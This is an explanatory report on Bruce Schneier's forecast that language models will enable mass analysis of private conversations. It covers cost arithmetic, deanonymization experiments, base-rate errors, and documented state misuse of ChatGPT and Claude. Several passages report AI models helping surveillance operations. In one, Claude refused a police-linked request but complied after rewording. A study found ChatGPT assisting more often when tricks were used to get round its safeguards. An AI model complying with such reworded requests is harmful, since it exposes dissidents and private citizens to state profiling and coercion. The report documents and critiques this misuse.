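# The "AI mass spying" argument: language models and the mass analysis of communications

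## Schneier's argument and the difference between surveillance and spying

The "AI mass spying" argument is a forecast that large language models will make it cheap to understand what whole populations say to each other, much as the internet made it cheap to record what they do. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on text. It can summarize, translate and classify what a user gives it and answer questions about it. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, set out the argument in *AI and Mass Spying*, a short essay that Slate published on 4 December 2023 and that he reposted on his blog the next day. The essay presents no data. It rests on a distinction between surveillance and spying, which most people use as interchangeable words.

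### Two reports from one detective

Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records what a person does, from spying, which finds out what a person says and requires somebody to listen and make sense of it. A private detective hired to spy on someone would hide a bug in the person's home or car, tap the phone, and report what the person said. The same detective hired for surveillance would report where the person went, whom they talked to, and what they bought.

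The difference between surveillance and spying is close to the one engineers and lawyers draw between metadata and content. Content is what a message says, and metadata is the record of who sent it to whom, when and from where. Schneier had already used the detective example to explain that distinction in *Metadata Equals Surveillance* (2013). He was responding to people, including President Obama, who had dismissed the US National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records as "just metadata". Schneier replied that metadata is exactly what you get from having someone followed, and he mentioned bugging only as a contrast. Ten years later he shifted the emphasis to bugging, arguing that mass surveillance had already arrived and that mass spying would come next.

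### The five premises

The essay does not number its steps. Set out in order, they run like this:

1. Human labour has limited spying on what people say. A wiretap delivers conversations, and so does the spyware that the firm NSO Group sells to governments for breaking into phones, but someone still has to sort through them.
2. Language models remove that limit. They can boil an hour's meeting down to a page, sort millions of conversations by topic, and tell you who is talking about what. They make mistakes, Schneier grants, but so do people, and nobody can copy a human analyst a million times.
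3. Somebody collects the conversations, or soon will, and can get at them. Schneier predicts flatly that all the data will be saved. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are always listening, he writes, and just aren't saving the conversations yet.
4. Governments and companies that can read the conversations will read them. Governments already practise mass surveillance, and advertisers would love to know people's moods and secrets (he expects Google to go back to mining Gmail).
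5. People who know that someone is reading them conform and censor themselves, as he says they already do under surveillance.

Schneier concludes that mass spying is coming, with machines listening to, reading and summarizing the conversations of a whole population. Law could stop it, but he doubts that it will, because "we haven't done anything to limit mass surveillance" and he sees no reason why spying should be different.

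The premises about labour and language models are claims about technology that people can test. The essay offers very little support for its premise about storage, yet the whole argument depends on it, since no model can summarize a conversation that nobody kept. The premise about self-censorship gives a reason to object to mass spying but does not help show that it will come. The premise about governments and companies is broader than it may seem, because some language models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the files and run the model on their own computers, where its developer cannot see how it is used. Spying could therefore go ahead even if a developer refused to help.

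Schneier bases his pessimism about law on a single, mostly American precedent. He told David Ruiz (2024) in *In conversation*, an interview for the security company Malwarebytes, that he was pessimistic in the near term and optimistic in the long term, and he pointed to the European Union as the place where privacy law was moving.

### What bulk understanding adds

Schneier gives two lists of questions. The first contains questions that surveillance data can already answer, such as where a person was last year, which red sedans drove down a particular road in the past month, and who bought all the ingredients for a pressure-cooker bomb. An ordinary database can handle these because the records have separate fields for details such as number plate, time and place.

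Conversations have no such columns. Schneier's first question about them is who has talked about a particular topic in the past month, and how the discussion has changed. A word search finds only the people who used the word. Workers planning a strike may never say "strike". They may say "Thursday" or "Maria's idea", which someone following the conversation would understand. Answering the second half of the question requires an account of how thousands of exchanges developed, which a word search can't provide.

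Another of his questions is whether someone told person A to do something A is known to have done. Call records would only show who A spoke to beforehand. To answer the question, a reader has to go through what those people said, recognise an instruction that may have been given as a hint or a joke, and match it to what A did.

Schneier suggests working out who gives orders to whom by looking for someone who gives similar instructions to a group of people, then for the people the group passes them on to. Repeating this produces a chart of the organisation. Metadata gives a poorer chart because it doesn't include what people say. It can show that someone calls twenty people every Monday, but not whether the caller runs a smuggling ring or is a school secretary.

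Confidants are even harder to identify. Schneier's method is to look at whom people tell their secrets to, but secrets aren't marked as secrets. One way to recognize them is to compare all of a person's conversations and find what they told one friend but kept from everyone else. Repeating this over time can show friendships and alliances forming and breaking.

One item on the list is a request for everyone who is plotting a crime, spreading a rumour or planning to attend a political protest. The same method is used to search for all three groups, so the choice of target depends only on the person asking.

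Storing everyone's conversations also lets investigators search the past. With a traditional wiretap, the police choose a suspect and record only what the suspect says from then on. If everyone's conversations are stored, an investigator who learns of an event today can find out who was discussing it months ago, without starting from a suspect. Location records have been searchable this way for years. Recorded speech could in principle have been searched this way too, but someone would have had to listen to everyone's recordings to find the few that mattered, so recordings were useful mainly to people who already knew whose to play. A language model can search the recordings without a person having to listen to them all.

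The economist and poet Zoë Hitzig gives a domestic example in *On the Grid*, an essay that credits Schneier with the idea. Ring, Amazon's brand of home cameras, had just added an AI tool for searching recorded footage. Hitzig imagines a user asking a later version what their partner did while they were away. The user would need only a vague hunch to ask.

### Three hard cases

Keyword filtering is hard to classify because it examines content, as spying does, but doesn't understand it. Schneier told Ruiz that it was "still very primitive", and his essay describes China's filters as coarse and easy to bypass. But understanding comes in degrees, so there is no sharp boundary between a filter and a language model. Jay Stanley's *Will ChatGPT Revolutionize Surveillance?*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes scanners in between, which look for several words or their synonyms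 close together and use the neighbouring words as context. A keyword scanner might ignore "fertilizer" and "truck", while a language model might flag the combination because its training text connects fertilizer with truck bombs, though the flag might well be mistaken.

*Metadata = Surveillance* (Schneier, 2014) takes an example from the Washington Post's reporting on the NSA's location data, in which two phones move towards each other, switch off, and come back on an hour later moving apart. Schneier presented this as surveillance both then and in 2023. An analyst who finds the pattern has grounds to think that two people met and intended to hide it, even though nobody overheard them. The case is surveillance if we classify it by what the agency collected, but the distinction between surveillance and spying fails if we classify it by what the analyst found out.

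Hitzig's definition of spying as "gleaning intent" through careful study of what people say, think and feel helps to show why. Schneier's definition depends on the raw material, while Hitzig's depends partly on the result. The two definitions agree about a bugged living room but start to differ about the switched-off phones.

Schneier's and Hitzig's definitions give opposite answers when a model infers intentions from purchases. Schneier's pressure-cooker question is a crude case of this, in which someone thought of the recipe and wrote a rule to match it. A language model might go through a year of card payments and suggest that the cardholder is about to leave a spouse, without anyone specifying a pattern to look for. Kobe Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *The age of spying*, applies Hitzig's definition to data of this sort. The Atlantic had reported that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's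 AI model, to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card transactions and search queries. Yank-Jacobs says that surveillance widens what the state can see, and that spying is the successful interpretation of it. By that standard the inference from card payments is spying, even though nobody has read a message, while Schneier's definition would class it as surveillance with more capable analysis.

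Schneier's version is easier to apply, since it is easier to check what an agency collected than what it understood. But his premise about labour does not quite match the distinction he draws. Hitzig notes that spying stayed labour-intensive because it meant analysing large amounts of unstructured data, including text, audio and video. Silent footage of a street contains no conversation, yet watching it used to take as long as listening to a phone call of the same length. Language models and related systems reduce the labour of analysing unstructured data, whether or not it contains conversation.

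### Who said it earlier

Gregory Brazeal had already identified labour as a limit on surveillance in *Mass Seizure and Mass Search* (2020), an article on how American constitutional law should treat digital searches. He wrote that when surveillance relied on paper and on human eyes and ears, the cost of labour and the difficulty of storing and using information severely limited how much of the public a state could monitor. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, could not afford to put a microphone in every home, let alone pay people to listen to them all. Brazeal thought that cheap digital technology had already lifted this limit. Schneier's narrower claim, that the limit had gone for metadata but remained for speech, is more plausible as a description of 2020.

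In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger and colleagues (2021) observed that sifting mass surveillance data had once taken millions of human analysts, and warned that language models might make it cheaper to identify dissenters and target censorship. They were thinking mainly of a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories chosen beforehand, such as "political dissent". Schneier, by contrast, describes a spy who can ask new questions at any time.

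Stanley came closest, in April 2023, eight months before the Slate essay, and also tested ChatGPT on two monitoring tasks. Stanley asked it to rate a list of statements for suspiciousness from 1 to 10, and to judge how favourably a set of published letters to the editor viewed Edward Snowden, the former contractor who exposed the NSA's programmes. By Stanley's account, it did the second task quite accurately. A handful of prompts is little evidence about wiretaps, but the test did show that one off-the-shelf model could switch from one monitoring task to another on request.

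In the 2014 column, Schneier noticed that Obama always said the NSA was not "listening in" on calls, and guessed that the agency might be recording, transcribing and analysing them by machine, with people reading the results very occasionally. He based this guess only on the president's choice of words. If the guess was right, machines had begun to take over some of the work about a decade before he wrote that they soon would.

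### What changed by 2026

In *AI and Spying*, Schneier (2026) reworked the essay for the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. He kept the detective, nearly all of the example questions and the closing doubt about law. He also repeated word for word the sentence "We are about to enter the era of mass spying", which he had first published more than two years earlier.

The changes are small, but one matters. Schneier dropped his flat prediction that all the data will be saved and instead writes that AI will make "vast troves of previously unprocessable data" searchable and understandable, both in bulk and backwards in time. This claim is safer because it concerns data that someone already holds, but it leaves open how much of everyone's conversations that data includes. He also added a mention of CALEA, a US law that makes it easier for police to tap phones, and brought back a question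 from 2014 about finding phones that stay close to a particular phone, to detect whether its owner is being followed.

The new version has 43 footnotes, but some add little evidence. Schneier cites his own Slate essay for the claims that surveillance helps social control and that corporations will spy on people. The note on the coarseness of Chinese censorship cites a newspaper guide to privacy policies. One of the better notes cites a Google list of customer projects. A car company on the list uses Google's Gemini model to sort passengers' conversations by content and raise alerts about risky situations.

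By the summer of 2026, Schneier was writing about automated analysis as something already happening rather than something to come. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), a July essay mostly about chilling effects, he and Jon Penney write that work which once needed human analysts is "now automated". A few days earlier, in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), Schneier had commented on a Financial Times report about intelligence services that search video in plain language. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, but with the new ones an officer can ask for two men handing over a bag, or for a vehicle that someone has recently repainted. Stanley explained in March 2025 that older systems recognised only what engineers had laboriously trained them on, whereas a model that combines vision with language might find a zebra without ever having seen a picture of one,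 from the general knowledge that a zebra is like a horse with stripes.

Schneier presents the video tools as a development of his mass-spying idea, and finds the ability to ask questions about footage the interesting part. In his own detective example, however, footage of two men and a bag would belong in the surveillance report, because it shows what the men did, not what they said.

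## What it costs to understand a population's conversations, and how accurate the result is

### The limit before language models

East Germany is a good test of Schneier's premise that the need for human labour has limited spying, because so many people worked for its secret police, the Stasi. By 1988 the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the German agency in charge of its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, so roughly one person in 57 worked for the Stasi in some way.

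Even that was not nearly enough to hear what everybody said. If each East German spoke for 100 minutes a day (an assumption), all the full-time staff, listening for eight hours a day, could have heard less than 3% of it. So the Stasi had to choose what to examine. In the country's 15 letter-sorting offices, staff in postal uniforms filtered the mail by set criteria, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records. From the 1970s the Stasi made growing use of machines that opened envelopes, but people still had to read the letters. Informers saved more work because they were already in the room and could report only the parts that seemed to matter, which is roughly the job that Schneier expects a language model to do.

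The BStU describes the result as "total surveillance". That is fair if it means that anyone could become a target, but the Stasi can't have listened to everyone. Schneier's premise therefore holds for coverage. But the Stasi still intimidated dissidents and disrupted opposition groups while hearing only a small fraction of what people said, so scarce labour did not keep East Germans safe.

Following people around ran into the same limit. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what it would cost US federal agents to secretly track a suspect's car for 28 days, with an agent's time priced at $50 an hour. Using five cars with one agent in each cost $275 an hour, or $184,800 for the full period. Hiding a radio beeper in the suspect's car cut the cost to about $105 an hour, because only two agents had to follow the signal. A GPS device cut it to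 $0.36 an hour. The cheapest phone company would report a phone's location for $30 a month, or $0.04 an hour.

The beeper cut the cost by a little over half. The cost fell much further only once nobody had to be on duty. Based on such large drops, Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat a new technique as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one.

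Their figures leave out the cost of equipment and, more importantly here, the cost of reviewing what the agents collect. Leaving out review is acceptable for location data, but reviewing is most of the work when the agents collect recorded speech.

### One day's talk from ten million people

This calculation of what it would cost to review all of a population's conversations is original to this report. All its inputs, including the prices, are round assumptions.

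If ten million people each speak 15,000 words a day at 150 words a minute, each talks for 100 minutes, and together they produce 16.7 million hours of speech a day. Listening to it all would take about 2.1 million people working eight-hour shifts, a fifth of the population, or nearly 3 million if the listeners get weekends off. At $20 an hour, their wages would be about $333 million a day.

Suppose the speech has already been transcribed. The day's 150 billion words make about 200 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process and companies charge for. At $0.10 per million tokens, reading them all once costs $20,000, or a fifth of a cent per person.

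Turning the speech into text probably costs far more. At ten cents per hour of audio, transcription adds $1.67 million a day, more than eighty times the cost of reading. The ranking doesn't depend much on the price chosen, because transcription is the larger item at anything above about an eighth of a cent per hour. The total is then about $1.7 million a day, or a little over $600 million a year. That is a lot of money, but it is about one two-hundredth of the wage bill for human listeners. (Typed messages need no transcription, so a government on a budget would start with those.)

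The $20,000 estimate may be too low. It assumes a small, cheap model, and one that costs fifty times as much per token would raise the cost of reading to $1 million a day. The estimate also leaves out the summaries, although companies charge for the text a model writes as well as the text it reads.

If an investigator later wants to search the past year's conversations for something nobody had thought to look for, rereading them costs $7.3 million, even with the cheap model. Searching stored summaries would cost much less, but the summaries contain only what seemed important at the time.

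The calculation leaves out collection, storage and the staff to act on the results. Storing the text costs little, at about a terabyte a day, though audio takes up much more space. Collection could cost more than everything else, because it means putting microphones near people or getting into their phones and messaging services. Staff costs don't fall with the price of tokens. If the system flags one person in a thousand each day, staff have to decide what to do about roughly ten thousand people every day.

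Even if the estimate for transcription and reading were ten times too low, machines would still cost a twentieth as much as the listeners. Schneier's claim that language models remove the labour limit looks right on price for listening and reading, but it is wrong for acting on what the machines find.

### What the experiments tested

A low price matters only if the models interpret text accurately. Researchers have tested this mostly on public posts because they can't freely read private messages.

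*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes the first large test, which used 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles. Two people spent a week working out each user's age, location, income and five other traits from the comments. The researchers then gave the comments to nine language models. GPT-4 did best, and its first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns.

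The human work took 112 hours, which the team priced at about $2,250, using the same $20 an hour as above. GPT-4 finished in 27.5 minutes for about $20, making it roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. This slightly overstates GPT-4's advantage, because the people also rated how certain and how difficult each label was. The accuracy figure also calls for caution, because it measures agreement with the two labellers, whose labels were never checked with the Reddit users, and because the team chose forums where people were likely to give away personal details.

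In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify people by name, rather than only infer their traits. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to work out who each person was. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess about nearly all the others. Its recall (the share of people it identified correctly) was 67%, and its precision (the share of its answers that were right) was 90%.

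Each profile cost between $1 and $4. At that price, ten million profiles would cost $10 million to $40 million, which a government could afford once and perhaps every year, but probably not every day.

In a second experiment, the team searched in the other direction, starting with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their system found 45% of them at 99% precision, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are favourable, because people who publicly link their accounts are easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. They also write that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator, and that the difference is the cost. If so, their results support Schneier's claim about labour quite directly.

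The test closest to intelligence work comes from Anthropic, which sells language models. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes 200 tasks built around fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. The material imitates what people post and send on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. A model had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person, and then sort people into targets, close associates of targets, and bystanders.

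The typical task contained about 37,000 words. Anthropic estimates that a human analyst would need two and a half hours to read them and much longer to analyse them. Claude Mythos Preview, the most accurate model in the test, took about 11 minutes to produce a full assessment. At that speed, about 31,000 copies running continuously could process what the ten million people in the calculation above say each day. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, linked accounts about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones.

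Anthropic generated all the messages with a model and warns that they contain repetitive and unnatural phrasing. It treats the scores as a way to compare models, not to predict how well they would do in real use. So the reading times are more useful than the accuracy scores.

Anthropic also ran a test on real text, where it could check the answers better than Staab and colleagues could. It gave six models a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users, drawn from a location-tagged 2010 collection, and asked where each user lived. The best model's median error was about 20 kilometres, close enough to find someone's city but usually not their home. For 135 users, or 8%, at least one model reliably came within a kilometre of home, although Anthropic thinks 23 of those were mostly lucky guesses.

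These experiments probably understate how easily a model could learn who people are from their private conversations, because people in private use each other's names and mention where they work. The experiments offer much weaker evidence that a model would understand what people mean. Friends tend not to explain themselves as people writing for strangers do, so "he's done it again" may be clear to two people and to nobody else. A model that had read years of their messages might follow it, but none of the experiments tested that or used transcripts of people talking over one another in a noisy room. There is also at least one report from outside the laboratory, of a Chinese office that replaced teams of analysts.

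### Rare plots and common dissent

A small error rate does much more damage in some searches than in others, so Schneier's reply that people also make mistakes is too simple. He had explained the reason for this difference seventeen years before the Slate essay.

Schneier (2006) argued in *Data Mining for Terrorists* that searching everyone's data for terrorist plots could not work. Data mining works for credit card fraud because thieves behave in similar ways, fraud is common, and a false alarm leads only to a phone call to the cardholder. Terrorist plots are rare and differ from one another, and every false alarm takes up investigators' time. He imagined a system that examines a trillion events a year, such as emails and purchases, in search of ten plots. If it wrongly flags one innocent event in a hundred, it produces a billion false alarms for every real plot, and the police have 27 million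 leads to check every day.

Some readers objected in the comments that he had rigged the comparison by counting credit cards on one side and trillions of events on the other. They had a point, but the argument survives if we count people. The share of flagged people who really are targets depends on three numbers:

share = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the proportion of the population who are targets), t is the proportion of targets the system catches, and f is the proportion of everyone else it wrongly flags. For example, a system might monitor a country of 100 million people, catch 99% of targets and wrongly flag 0.1% of everyone else. These rates are invented and are generous to the system.

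| Who the system looks for | Targets in the population | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 1,000 | 990 | about 100,000 | about 1% |
| Protest-goers | 1,000,000 | 990,000 | about 99,000 | about 91% |

The system is equally accurate in both searches, but almost all the people it flags as plotters are flagged wrongly, while most of those it flags as protest-goers are flagged correctly, because there are a thousand times as many protest-goers as plotters. Schneier's example query covers both groups, but his earlier argument implies that the search for protest-goers would work far better.

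Rudmin (2006), in *The Politics of Paranoia and Intimidation*, had made the same comparison with American figures. If there were 1,000 terrorists among 300 million people, and a system caught 40% of them and wrongly flagged 0.01% of everyone else, about 1.3% of the people it flagged would be terrorists. Rudmin then applied the analysis to the 30% of voters who, according to a poll that month, wanted President Bush impeached. A system looking for them could wrongly flag 1% of other people, a hundred times the earlier rate, and still be right about 98% of the time. Schneier shared the analysis in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, a post that includes the remark that such surveillance is useful for monitoring political opposition.

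False flags can also be a problem when a government looks for common kinds of dissent. If the system in the table wrongly flags 1% of people instead of 0.1%, only half of the supposed protest-goers are real ones. Repeated screening adds more errors. Someone with a 0.1% chance of a false flag each day has about a 31% chance of at least one in a year, if the errors are independent. A crude system may be enough to find people who hold an opinion shared by a third of the country, but a government needs a fairly good one to find the 1% who will attend a protest on Saturday.

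Whether a list that is 1% plotters is useful depends on what it costs to investigate the people on it. Schneier thought such a list useless, but one reader of the Rudmin post thought it sounded rather useful, because an agency would have to look at only about a hundred people to find one terrorist. Following all 101,000 flagged people in the table by car for four weeks, at Bankston and Soltani's rates, would cost nearly $19 billion. Tracking their phones through the cheapest carrier would cost about $3 million. Cheap surveillance therefore makes inaccurate spying more usable, though about 100,000 of the people under investigation would be innocent.

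### Checking the flags again

An obvious response to false alarms is to have a machine check the flags before any person sees them. A commenter on Schneier's 2006 essay described a similar process in medicine, where doctors screen many people with a test that misses few cases, then use a more precise test on those who test positive.

A second pass over everyone the first pass flagged as a plotter would cost only about $400,000, at $4 a person, the top of Lermen and colleagues' range. If the second pass had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 980 plotters and about 100 innocent people on the list, raising the share of plotters from 1% to 91%.

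There is some evidence that checking helps. In the search for Hacker News accounts, Lermen and colleagues first shortlisted similar profiles automatically. One model then picked the most likely candidate, and a stronger model checked the choice. These two steps raised recall from 4% to 45% at 99% precision.

But the arithmetic holds only if the mistakes are independent, and two models reading the same transcript will often make the same mistake. A joke about blowing up the office may look like a threat to both. If the transcription software turned "bored" into "bomb", both models will read "bomb". If the second pass repeats half of the first pass's false alarms, about 50,000 innocent people stay on the list, and only 2% of the people on it are plotters. The second pass would have to clear 99% of the innocent people for even half of the remaining names to be plotters. New evidence, such as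 travel records or an interview, would help more than another reading of the same words, but it also costs more.

Lermen and colleagues report a result that seems to overcome the problem of rarity. They split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, and tested whether their system could match the two when most users had no match. They calculated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the system could find at least 9% of the matches with 90% precision.

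The test was too small to show whether the system would work on very rare targets. At those odds, 90% precision requires a false alarm rate of about one in a million, and the test included only about 5,000 users without a match. A system that raised no false alarms among 5,000 people could still have a false alarm rate as high as six in 10,000, and then fewer than 2% of the matches it reported would be correct.

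This assumes that the people running the system mind being wrong. Rudmin doubted that the US government did, and pointed to the innocent people on its no-fly lists. To a government that wants to discourage protest, wrongly flagging 99,000 people as protest-goers may matter very little, and frightening some of them might even help. It would still need staff to question or arrest people, but far fewer if a computer can impose the penalty, such as blocking an account.

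## What governments and companies have been found doing

Schneier assumes that governments and companies will read conversations once they can. That is a claim about behaviour, and low prices don't prove it. Most of the evidence since 2025 comes from journalists and from AI companies, which publish reports on customers they have banned. Much of it concerns public posts, while Schneier was thinking mainly of calls and closed chats. Some of it concerns systems that may only have been proposed. Anyone selling a system also has a reason to exaggerate what it does, so the source of a claim matters.

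### Sales pitches and status reports

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users probably worked in China. They wrote in Chinese and were active during mainland office hours. Some had ChatGPT write sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", a tool for reading posts and comments on sites such as X, Facebook, Telegram and Reddit. According to the pitches, the tool searched for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

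Another account in the group used ChatGPT to fix code that appeared to belong to the tool. The model named most often in the code was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had run the tool on OpenAI's models. It couldn't tell whether the tool had run elsewhere and couldn't verify the pitches.

The case is good evidence of intent, since somebody expected Chinese security agencies to want a system that finds protesters abroad, and worked on building one. It also suggests that they didn't think they needed a leading model, as Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a good laptop. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) notes that OpenAI's policies forbid using AI for communications surveillance, but these users seem to have needed ChatGPT mostly for paperwork and debugging.

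It is not evidence that anyone was reading private conversations, since people usually announce demonstrations publicly so that others will come.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes two more plans. One user wanted promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China. The second system would be surveillance in Schneier's sense, because it concerns journeys. ChatGPT did no monitoring in either case, and OpenAI calls its findings a limited snapshot of individual users.

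OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT polish status reports on campaigns to harass and silence critics. The reports described teams systematically using AI to monitor and profile people, mostly with open-weight models on the teams' own computers. One report claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI found real accounts and hashtags that matched some of the harassment, but it couldn't confirm the claim about the models. Another report claimed that 300 people in the province worked on these campaigns, which suggests that the work still required many staff despite the use of AI.

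OpenAI's next update, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes users whose vocabulary resembled that of China's police. They asked ChatGPT to plan a system for watching "key persons" on social media, and it gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data.

Most of OpenAI's evidence about monitoring is text that users wanted to show a client or a boss. It is a good guide to what officials and contractors want, but it doesn't reliably show what they have working.

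### Chinese and Iranian operations that used Claude

Anthropic could see more because some of its users relied on Claude for the analysis itself. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a series of surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July of that year.

One was a Chinese intelligence desk for religious affairs. Its targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists, and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Claude translated and summarized material in several languages and turned it into dossiers, each with a space for scandals and other "grab handles" that officials could use as leverage. Anthropic writes that the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month.

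This working system supports Schneier's claim about labour more directly than any experiment does. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted the investigations, and its detailed account describes one operator running four streams of work. Even 2,000 a month would be about 90 per working day. One person checking them all would have about five minutes for each, so either the investigations are short or nobody checks them closely. The sources were mostly social media and other published material.

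A second Chinese operation targeted closed chats, extracting messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels with tools separate from Claude. The operators then had Claude turn the messages into profiles of people connected with Uyghurs in Syria. The profiles identified people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. The operators also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could pressure. Claude then helped them write to possible recruits in Syrian Arabic, which the operators didn't speak.

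People seldom say that they are disillusioned, so this is the kind of question that Schneier expected language models to answer. WhatsApp's encryption doesn't prevent such analysis, because any member of a group can read its messages and pass them on. The operation was still far from reading a whole population's messages. Some of its targets were members of Uyghur units in the Syrian army, whom many intelligence services would have watched anyway, but the same operators also tracked Uyghur businesses in Syria and journalists abroad. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operators were contractors for Chinese state security.

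Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units in Iran that it links, with high confidence, to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude in an analysis of 155,216 tweets, which produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Both units entered what they collected into a central system, where a person's file listed their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts and had a tab marked "action".

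The tweets were public, and the analysis was partly a map of who was connected to whom, which falls on the surveillance side of Schneier's distinction. One person reading ten tweets a minute could have got through them in about 32 working days. Claude therefore saved the unit a useful amount of work, but much less than the total suggests.

### Mali's Lakana 360

The case closest to Schneier's scenario is in Mali. Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably a consultant in the capital, Bamako, had used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a platform built for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls.

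The platform can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings, much as Schneier did from the switched-off phones. An officer can also enter any phone number and get a dossier written by a language model. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the dossier component's warrant check was removed at the consultant's request. The component can also keep records indefinitely.

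Anthropic's statements about whether Claude wrote the dossiers appear to conflict. The introduction to the surveillance cases says that Claude designed the software and did not analyse the dossiers. The case study says that the consultant "directed Claude to generate intelligence dossiers on any tasked phone number", but also that the platform ran entirely on local models, meaning models on the agency's own machines. The most natural reading is that Claude wrote the program, and a local model writes the dossiers when officers ask for them.

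On that reading, Anthropic's ban came too late to stop the spying. It ended the consultant's access to Claude and the design work that depended on it, but the agency had already installed the platform. A company that sells access to a model can cut off a customer who uses it to read messages every day, but it can't shut off finished software that runs on somebody else's model.

Lakana 360 still differs from mass spying in Schneier's sense. It collects data from nearly everyone with a phone, but an officer gets a dossier by choosing a number, much as the police choose whom to wiretap, rather than by asking who in the country has been discussing a strike. Anthropic doesn't say in its written account how much of what people said goes into a dossier, as opposed to whom they called and where they were. Anthropic saw the platform being built, so its account is better evidence of the design than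 of how well the system works.

### Whether cheaper spying reaches more people

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but doesn't fundamentally change whom governments target. Anthropic's cases mostly fit this. China was watching Uyghurs, Tibetans and Falun Gong, and Iran was watching its opposition, long before either had a language model.

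But a government can keep the same enemies and target much less important people among them. The religious-affairs desk profiled private citizens as well as cardinals, and one of its subjects taught at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. In another Chinese case, a user linked to the police got Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean a coercive summons or close monitoring of their movements and communications. People like these used to be protected because they weren't important enough to justify an analyst's time.

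Claude had refused that user's first request but complied after some rewording. It also refused the Syria operation's requests for help with covert interrogation and the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling, though it helped those units with much of their surveillance software. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) found that ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests and 40 of 55 that used tricks to get round its safeguards. Hussain chose the requests to explore what the chatbot would produce, so the results don't show how often it helps with such requests in general.

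The companies' reports cover only the users they caught, and catching them involves examining people's chats, which is itself a concern. Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases, so they aren't typical. Neither company can see an agency that uses only open-weight models, and Klein told Axios that some users had switched to them when Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble. The reports therefore show that this kind of spying happens, but not how common it is. OpenAI also presents its findings as part of its case for "democratic AI", which gives it a reason to feature Chinese users.

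### Palestinian phone calls

Better evidence that machines analyse private conversations comes from the West Bank and Gaza, and doesn't depend on an AI company's account of its customers. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a 2025 investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was training a large language model on millions of intercepted conversations. Three security sources confirmed that the model existed, and an officer who said he led the project had described it in a public lecture. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters couldn't establish whether the army had used it.

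Unit 8200 had the conversations because it had already collected and stored them, as Schneier's premise about storage requires. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* summarizes reporting, based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources, about a system that went into operation in 2022 and stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' mobile calls a day.

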